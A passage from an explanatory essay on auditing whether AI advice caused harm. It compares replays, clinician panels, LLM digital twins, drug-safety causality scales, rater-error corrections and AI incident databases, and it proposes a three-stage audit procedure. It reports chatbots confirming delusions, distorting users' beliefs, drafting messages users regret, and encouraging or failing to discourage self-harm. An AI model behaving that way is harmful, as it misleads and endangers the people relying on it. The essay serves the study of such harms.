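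Sardianos and colleagues' rules about what an investigator may conclude are more useful here. A plausible story drawn from a log is only a hypothesis. A sealed and complete record supports a description of what happened. A claim about causation also needs evidence from replays, and naming a responsible party needs confirmation from independent records held by another organisation. If a supplier silently changes a model that outsiders can't inspect, replays may be meaningless, and the investigator should make no causal claim from them. Sardianos and colleagues say the largest gap in their design is the question of when a replay is valid.

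### The person can't be re-run

In the hospital model, M = f(X, U), a replay changes the output, X, and holds the other influences on the decision, U, fixed. A determinism capsule can store most of U for an AI agent, including the seed, the model version and some tool responses. For a clinician, U includes her memory, her tiredness and what a nurse said in the corridor. If she rereads the file with a correct label, U may differ because she remembers the patient and knows how he fared.

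Audita's exact verdicts require every component to be repeatable, so a human supervisor can sign messages but can't take part in an exact replay. Her record would show that she cited the label when she discharged the patient. Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission that one message led to another. That is too strong an inference for a person, because she might cite the label to justify a decision she had already made, or be influenced by it and cite only the blood result. HANSARD doesn't accept an AI agent's account of its own reasoning as evidence of a cause, and an auditor should be equally careful with a clinician's citation, though it is good evidence that she saw the label.

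Re-running the AI still answers part of the question. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose in 3 of 100 repeats of the same conversation, the user was unlucky, and a correct answer is a realistic baseline. If it gives the wrong dose in 97, the error was built into that version. Re-running the AI doesn't show how the user would have responded to each answer, so the auditor needs a substitute for the user.

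### Asking the person

People's impressions of advice may not reflect its effect on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

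Equal averages can hide opposite effects, but these results still suggest caution when a user says that a chatbot "convinced" them. The user may only be judging the quality of the advice.

### Testing similar people

An auditor can give the saved file to other clinicians and randomly vary the label. Suppose 45 of the 50 clinicians who see the wrong label send the patient home, compared with 5 of the 50 who see the correct label. If the original clinician was like a random member of this panel, the probability that the wrong label caused her decision is at least 40/45, or 0.89. The hospital's general rates gave only 0.75, because they average over patients for whom the label mattered less.

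Even with 100 clinicians, sampling error leaves that bound between about 0.74 and 0.95. The panel also can't see the patient's face or feel the pressure of a full waiting room, and its members may be more careful because they know it's a test. I still prefer this evidence to the clinician's own account, because the panel makes actual decisions with both labels.

### Simulating the person with a model

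A language model would be far cheaper than a panel. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with 50 people from an earlier experiment. Those people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The experiment covered five subjects and three levels of confidence in the wording, which gives 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination.

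The most accurate simulation missed the rates at which people relied on the AI by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded confident about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time, but one smaller model simulating them did so 5% of the time and another 95%. The best simulation's estimates of the differences between academic subjects were off by 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6-point error from assuming no differences at all. A fresh sample of people would be off by about 3.5 points through chance alone. These were open models from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but an auditor would have to test them against real people before relying on them.

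A more ambitious approach is to build a "digital twin", a model that has detailed information about one person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, which was about 88% of people's consistency when they answered the same questions again, so that consistency was itself only about 82%. Even if the clinician could decide afresh with the same label, she might decide differently.

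A twin can achieve this kind of high accuracy without capturing the individual. If nine in ten clinicians would discharge a patient, a model that always predicts "discharge" will be right about most of them but wrong about every clinician who would decide otherwise. Wang and colleagues found that twins could reproduce average effects in experiments but provided little information about which people differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that simulated personalities often stayed close to what is typical in the population, even when their average error was low.

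A simulation of the clinician might therefore add little to what is already known from her colleagues' rates. Her own past decisions are probably a better basis for it than a personality questionnaire. The auditor should hold some of them back and, before relying on the simulation, check whether it predicts them more accurately than her colleagues' average does, especially in files where the label was wrong.

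## Which methods can auditors apply across many cases?

Giving one file to 100 clinicians, half of whom see a corrected label, is a reasonable way to investigate a single death, but an auditor with several thousand files needs a method that takes minutes per case. Drug regulators have had the same problem for decades. For example, a doctor reports that a patient developed a rash a week after taking a drug. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the drug, but regulators still have to sort the reports.

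### How drug safety experts sort reports

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. One of the two frequently used methods is a questionnaire that Naranjo published in 1981. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, scoring "unknown" as 0. The last column suggests the closest equivalent for AI advice.

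| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Equivalent for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Experiments or earlier cases in which similar errors changed decisions |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | The person saw the output before deciding |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | The person reversed the decision after seeing a correction |
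| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | None for the same decision |
| Could other causes have produced the reaction on their own? | −1 | +2 | Other advice, the person's own judgement, the disease |
| Did the reaction also appear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | The person made the same decision after a neutral output |
| Did tests find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | None |
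| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | A more emphatic or repeated output had more effect |
| Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | The person followed similar wrong advice before |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Records confirm the harm |

A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

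The other common method has no points. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* describes six categories for use in the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme:

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | What happened after the patient stopped the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | A plausible response |
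| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | A reasonable response |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | May be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | Not a criterion |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | | |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, and no way to get more | | |

"Certain" also requires a specific, recognised kind of reaction and, if necessary, evidence that the reaction returned on re-exposure. The assessor usually starts with "possible" or "probable", checks whether the criteria fit, and moves up or down one category at a time.

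According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, standard categories can reduce disagreement between assessors, but they can't prove that the drug caused the event, measure how much it contributed or give an accurate probability.

### How well do the raters agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck:

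kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

In the experiment by Mouton and colleagues, four experienced raters in Cape Town judged 48 suspected drug reactions. For each case, two raters used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. The pairs using WHO-UMC chose the same category in 34 of the 48 cases (kappa 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.80). The pairs using the Liverpool tool agreed in 22 cases (kappa 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.46).

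Surprisingly, the explicit questions did worse. The raters complained that the flowchart gave no clear path when the patient had died, when nobody had stopped the drug, or when a second drug might be responsible. Auditors of AI advice will often face similar cases, where the patient has died, the tool is still in use, or there was a second adviser.

The raters also leaned towards different answers whichever method they used, one towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely". If one reviewer gets all the files from one hospital and another gets all the files from a second, a difference between the reviewers will look like a difference between the hospitals. Auditors can avoid this by assigning files at random.

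The choice of form can matter more than the choice of rater. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators rated 40 cases with Naranjo's questions and then with the new tool. Their inter-rater kappa with Naranjo's questions was 0.45. They called 3% of the reactions "definite" using those questions and 45% using the new tool. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, start from the same problem, that the answer varies with the method, and compare ten such methods on 44 hospital cases. An auditor therefore can't treat "probable" as a particular percentage.

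Agreement may be lower still when the question involves what somebody should have done. Six reviewers who judged whether 50 drug reactions were avoidable reached a kappa of only 0.31, according to *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*.

All these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Raters who share a mistaken belief about a drug will agree with each other and be wrong.

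### Which drug criteria work for AI advice?

Of the criteria used to judge causation in medicine, timing is the easiest to apply to AI advice. Meilia and colleagues call it the only element that must be present in every causal relationship. Auditors can often use a log to find, to the second, when an output appeared, whereas a patient may not remember when he took a pill.

Alternative causes also matter, but Naranjo's scoring handles them badly. If a second reader's opinion would have been enough to send the patient home, the label loses a point, even though the label is still a cause under the NESS test. When the patient is sick, the disease is also nearly always an alternative cause.

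Re-exposure is the hardest drug-safety test to apply to AI advice, because a clinician can't face the same case afresh. Auditors can partly make up for this by looking at her decisions in other cases. If she usually sends patients home when the tool wrongly says "low risk", and usually keeps similar patients when the tool is off, that resembles a reaction that comes and goes with the drug. Occasionally the supplier corrects a label within the hour and the clinician calls the patient back, which is like stopping the drug.

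The main difficulty is that the drug scales don't account for a human decision. Suppose an auditor treats the wrong label as the drug and the patient's injury as the reaction. Earlier evidence of such harm adds 1 point, the injury coming after the label adds 2, and medical records of the injury add 1, while the disease as an alternative cause subtracts 1. If everything else is unknown, the total is 3, which is rated "possible". The total is the same whether the clinician sent the patient home or kept him in hospital, but the probability that the label caused the harm is at least 0.60 in the first case and at most 0.17 in the second. Auditors would do better to use the categories only for the link between the label and the decision, and let a medical specialist judge whether the decision caused the injury.

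Drug safety experts also seldom rely on one report. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* says that identifying a safety problem typically takes several reports of the same event. The centre judges the reports together using criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, including the strength of an association and whether it recurs in different settings. Thirty reports of users who took the same wrong dose after the same chatbot answer would likewise be stronger evidence than any one of them, provided the reports were independent and did not all repeat one news story.

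### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Language models can read far more files than people can. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values.

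They separated the potential for such harm from signs that it had happened. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, or if a user hands over decisions about a relationship and Claude writes the messages. Auditors can judge this potential from the chat alone, but actual harm depends on what the user then believed or did.

The rating had three stages. A cheap model first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as ordinary coding help, leaving 110,233. A stronger model then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, the stronger model also checked for signs of actual harm.

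Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Some moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, and fewer than 1% of those on software. Signs of actual harm were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the researchers found none for value judgements.

The rule for actions requires explicit evidence that the user did something because of what Claude said in that conversation. The user must also express regret or recognise that the action didn't reflect their own judgement. For example, "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" shows a causal link, but "I made a terrible decision last week" doesn't. If the link is unclear, the model outputs "unknown" or "no". The rule for beliefs is looser, since a user's statement that a false belief grew stronger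 during the conversation can be enough.

Requiring explicit evidence keeps the model from inventing causal links, but it misses harms that occur after the chat ends. The regret requirement also excludes people who still think the advice was good, so it is likely to miss those whom an AI system has misled most thoroughly. *Who's in Charge?* reports that most users who had acted on distorted beliefs kept believing them. It also reports that, in a separate set of conversations rated by users, the ones with signs of such beliefs received more approval than average.

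Ordinary mistakes may not count either, because regret about a factual error is not enough to meet the rule for actions. A user who took a wrong dose on Claude's advice and came back to complain might be missing from the 0.018%, though the case could count as a distorted belief.

The rule can also lead raters to count too many cases, because it lets them rely on users' own explanations. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote statements like "you made me do stupid things". Such statements are evidence of influence, but someone in the middle of a quarrel might have sent an equally hurtful message without Claude's help. The rule doesn't require raters to consider what the user would otherwise have done.

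### How the researchers checked the ratings

To test the ratings of potential harm, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5, the model used in the main analysis, chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, confusing "mild" with "moderate" still counts as being within one level, and the study uses the boundary between those two levels to decide which conversations to examine for actual harm.

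In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first screening also discarded about 12% of those that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

The researchers had much less evidence about the ratings of actual harm. They adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples", and they found no examples for value judgements. When real cases are this scarce, even a low rate of false alarms can make a count unreliable. The researchers argue that false alarms must be rare, because a careless classifier would have produced many of them in the large dataset they searched, but this is a fair argument only against a very high rate.

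### Correcting a count for rater error

Two numbers describe a rater's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rater flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that the rater correctly leaves alone. The flagged cases are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

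true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 2% of 10,000 cases as harm caused by AI advice, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. The true share is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01), or about 1.4%, which is about 145 cases. The reviewers caught about 101 of these and missed 44. The other 99 flagged cases are false alarms, so an auditor who picks a flagged file has about an even chance of finding a true case.

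| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if reviewers flag 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 2.9% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 99% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 98% | 0% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 99% | 1.3% |

Changing the sensitivity by ten points barely changes the estimate, but changing the specificity by half a point can halve it. At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed specificity must be wrong or chance has distorted the count.

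Auditors would need to check a great many cases to know specificity this precisely. If reviewers wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 known clean cases, the best estimate of specificity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The true share could then be from 0.2% to 2.1%, even if we knew the sensitivity exactly.

The same arithmetic applies to the Claude conversations. The 0.018% for actions is about 270 conversations, and the study reports about 13,000 with moderate or severe potential for harmful actions. If the final classifier was run only on those, a false-alarm rate of about 2% would account for all 270. The corresponding figures for beliefs are about 720 and 7,200, so the false-alarm rate would have to be about 10%. Given the qualitative examples, it's unlikely that every detection was false, but a handful of checked cases can't rule out that many were.

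An auditor can avoid relying on a single specificity figure by having better-informed reviewers recheck the flagged files and a random sample of the rest. But these reviewers still can't observe what would have happened without the AI's advice. Unlike an infection, which a laboratory can test for, causation is usually judged by expert consensus. If the experts share a bias, corrections based on the recheck will reproduce it.

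### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect reports of AI harm, mostly from the news, so their editors have even less evidence about what caused the harm. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms in which an AI system is "implicated", and its editors don't judge whether each allegation is true. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe causation with a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and accept that the answer may be impossible to find.

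CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied a stricter scheme to nearly 300 of the AI Incident Database's incidents between 2022 and 2024. An AI harm had to be directly linked to the system's behaviour, and coders marked whether the link was clear with "yes", "no" or "maybe". According to the database, "yes" meant among other things that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". That is a very weak but-for test, since almost any harm that follows advice might not have occurred with different advice.

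According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two people classified each incident independently, and others then reviewed their work. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between coders but didn't remove it. They give no figure for agreement.

Other researchers have coded similar reports in different ways:

- In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two coders recorded whether the nearest source of harm was mainly human or technical, and settled disagreements by discussion. When they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. A chatbot had convinced a user to have their dog put down, so the coders assumed that this was the wrong choice.
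- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, first checks whether harm occurred and whether AI contributed. It then names the organisations that provided or deployed the system. A private user is not a deployer, so someone who acts on a chatbot's advice at home isn't one of the responsible parties in the data.
- Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, use a separate category for events where a human acted on an AI's output. It contains 36 of their 487 records, and 31 of the 36 involved actual harm.

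The separate category is the most useful of these ideas for AI advice. However, Kumar and colleagues mark the causal role as debatable in 113 records, and they publish no agreement statistics because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. Among the records where the AI itself acted, 33% involved actual harm. They show that reassigning the doubtful records could lower that share to as little as 27% or raise it to as much as 42%. An auditor can calculate the same kind of range instead of forcing each doubtful file into a category.

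*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best agreement figures, from a study that coded 1,331 incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, two coders' agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for what went wrong, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Firm conclusions conventionally require more than 0.80. Agreement on whether to flag a possible worst case was lower, with a kappa of 0.58. The paper describes its links between failures and harms only as documented associations, not as causal.

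Their scheme allows one main failure per incident. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They list the detector's unreliability as the main failure and the lack of a human check before the police responded as a contributing factor, which they don't count. When a mistaken output and a human decision are both necessary for a harm, a scheme like this counts only one of them.

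MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. If experts agree no better on AI incidents than on drug reactions, the model's classifications still contain many errors.

### Comparing the tools

The effort in this table is a rough estimate for a case like the triage patient's.

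| Tool | Question answered | Data needed | Effort per case | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Would the baseline have prevented this harm? | Evidence of what the person would have decided and what would have followed | Hours to days | Guessing the alternative decision; missing redundant causes |
| NESS and Halpern-Pearl | Was the output a cause, even if something else was enough? | A causal model, including an equation for the decision | Days | The verdict changes with the chosen variables |
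| Attributable fraction | How many extra harms did the group suffer? | Rates of harm with the output and under the baseline | None after the study | Comparing groups that already differed |
| Probability of causation | How likely is it that the output caused this harm? | The same rates, and preferably the decision | Minutes | Treating a lower bound as the answer |
| Experiments on wrong advice | How often does wrong advice change decisions? | Participants and a comparison group | None after the study | Applying results to unlike people or errors |
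| Drug-safety scales | How strong is the evidence in this file? | An ordinary case file | Minutes | Raters disagree, and categories aren't probabilities |
| Automated reading of chats | How often do users show signs of harm? | Conversation logs | Seconds | False alarms and harms outside the chat |
| Incident coding | What kinds of harm do people report? | News and other public reports | Minutes to hours | Treating reported cases as typical |

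Auditors can apply the attributable fraction to thousands of cases, but it doesn't identify individual causes. It therefore works better in combination with the formal tests, which can identify those causes but are too slow to use on that many cases.

### A procedure in three stages

The following procedure combines these methods. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it on real cases. The auditor first writes down the baseline, what counts as a wrong output, and how soon after the output a harm must occur to count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking how many events of a given kind happened in a given period among a group of people exposed in a given way. For the triage tool, the question might be "Among patients whom the tool wrongly labelled low risk, how many came to harm within 30 days?"

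The auditor first estimates the group total by comparing the rate of harm after wrong outputs with the rate under the baseline, ideally in a trial that hides or corrects the output for some people. In the fictitious hospital, the total is 120 when the baseline is correct labels.

A count of reported incidents can't replace this comparison because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it mixes how readily people report harm, how many people use the system, and how often it harms them. The result also depends on whether auditors count database entries or conversations. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because a few entries described problems affecting many users, they put the number of such conversations at 2 in 2024 and between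 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 10 harms to more than 1,000. An auditor of a general chatbot may have to report only a minimum number of harms, because most of its users' decisions and injuries are unrecorded.

**The second step is to sort the cases by whether the person followed the output.** In the hospital, 200 of the 260 harmed patients went home as the label suggested, and 60 stayed. Sorting these files takes minutes if the hospital recorded the decision. The auditor should also set aside cases where the clinician saw the label only after deciding, and mark cases where she had planned to keep the patient before seeing it. Files with no recorded decision go in a separate pile, classed as "conditional" while someone looks for the record and "unassessable"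 if it doesn't exist.

"Followed" doesn't mean "caused", since 200 harmed patients went home but the group total is only 120. This sorting may still be enough to decide whether to notify a regulator, because EU law requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

**Third, auditors can reserve full causal models for a random sample and the gravest cases.** Suppose an auditor draws 40 of the 200 files at random. Two reviewers examine each file independently, ask a specialist about the patient's prospects, and if possible show the file with different labels to other clinicians. If they conclude the label caused the harm in 24 of the 40, the estimate for all 200 is again 120, with a sampling range of roughly 90 to 150.

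The auditor fully reviews all deaths and other very serious harms, even those outside the sample. The auditor should keep reviews of cases outside the sample out of the average, because patients chosen for the severity of their injuries may not be typical. For the remaining files, the auditor gives a range of probabilities rather than a verdict, based on the clinician's decision.

Sorting cases before the detailed review also reduces the effect of reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers are wrong one time in ten, whether or not a wrong label caused the harm. If they examined all 1,520 harmed patients, they would blame wrong labels for 248 harms, about twice the true number of 120, mostly because they would count harms that the labels hadn't caused. If they examined only the 200 patients who were sent home in line with a wrong label, they would count 116.

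Auditors can also use the sample to check the group total. If they estimate 120 harms by comparing rates but 180 from the reviewers' findings, the reviewers may be blaming the label too readily, or the comparison groups may not have been alike. The label may also have brought forward harms that would have happened anyway, which the reviewers might count but the comparison of rates would leave out.

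### Where the procedure could fail

Every stage depends on knowing which outputs were wrong. But an accurate answer from a chatbot may still mislead someone who asked the wrong question, and an auditor who starts with a list of errors will miss that person's injury.

Sorting cases by whether the clinician followed the tool works poorly for missed warnings. Every clinician who sees no alert and does nothing has in a sense followed the tool, so nearly all the files fall into one category. The auditor then has to rely on the group total and the sample.

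Advice can also influence people who don't follow it. For example, a clinician might override the label but still be reassured enough by it to choose an ordinary ward. Auditors would classify her patient's case as "not followed" and wouldn't examine it closely unless he died. Sampling a few of those cases as well would at least show whether this happens often.

The random sample can correct for chance but not for a bias the reviewers share, such as hindsight. If someone removes the outcome from the file, reviewers could judge the link between the label and the decision before they learn what happened. Even then, two reviewers who agree may only have made the same guess about what the clinician would have done otherwise.

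Auditors could also choose samples that are too small because full reviews take so long. If each review takes two working days, 40 reviews take 80. With 10 files, a result of 6 would be consistent with about 60 to 170 harms among the 200.
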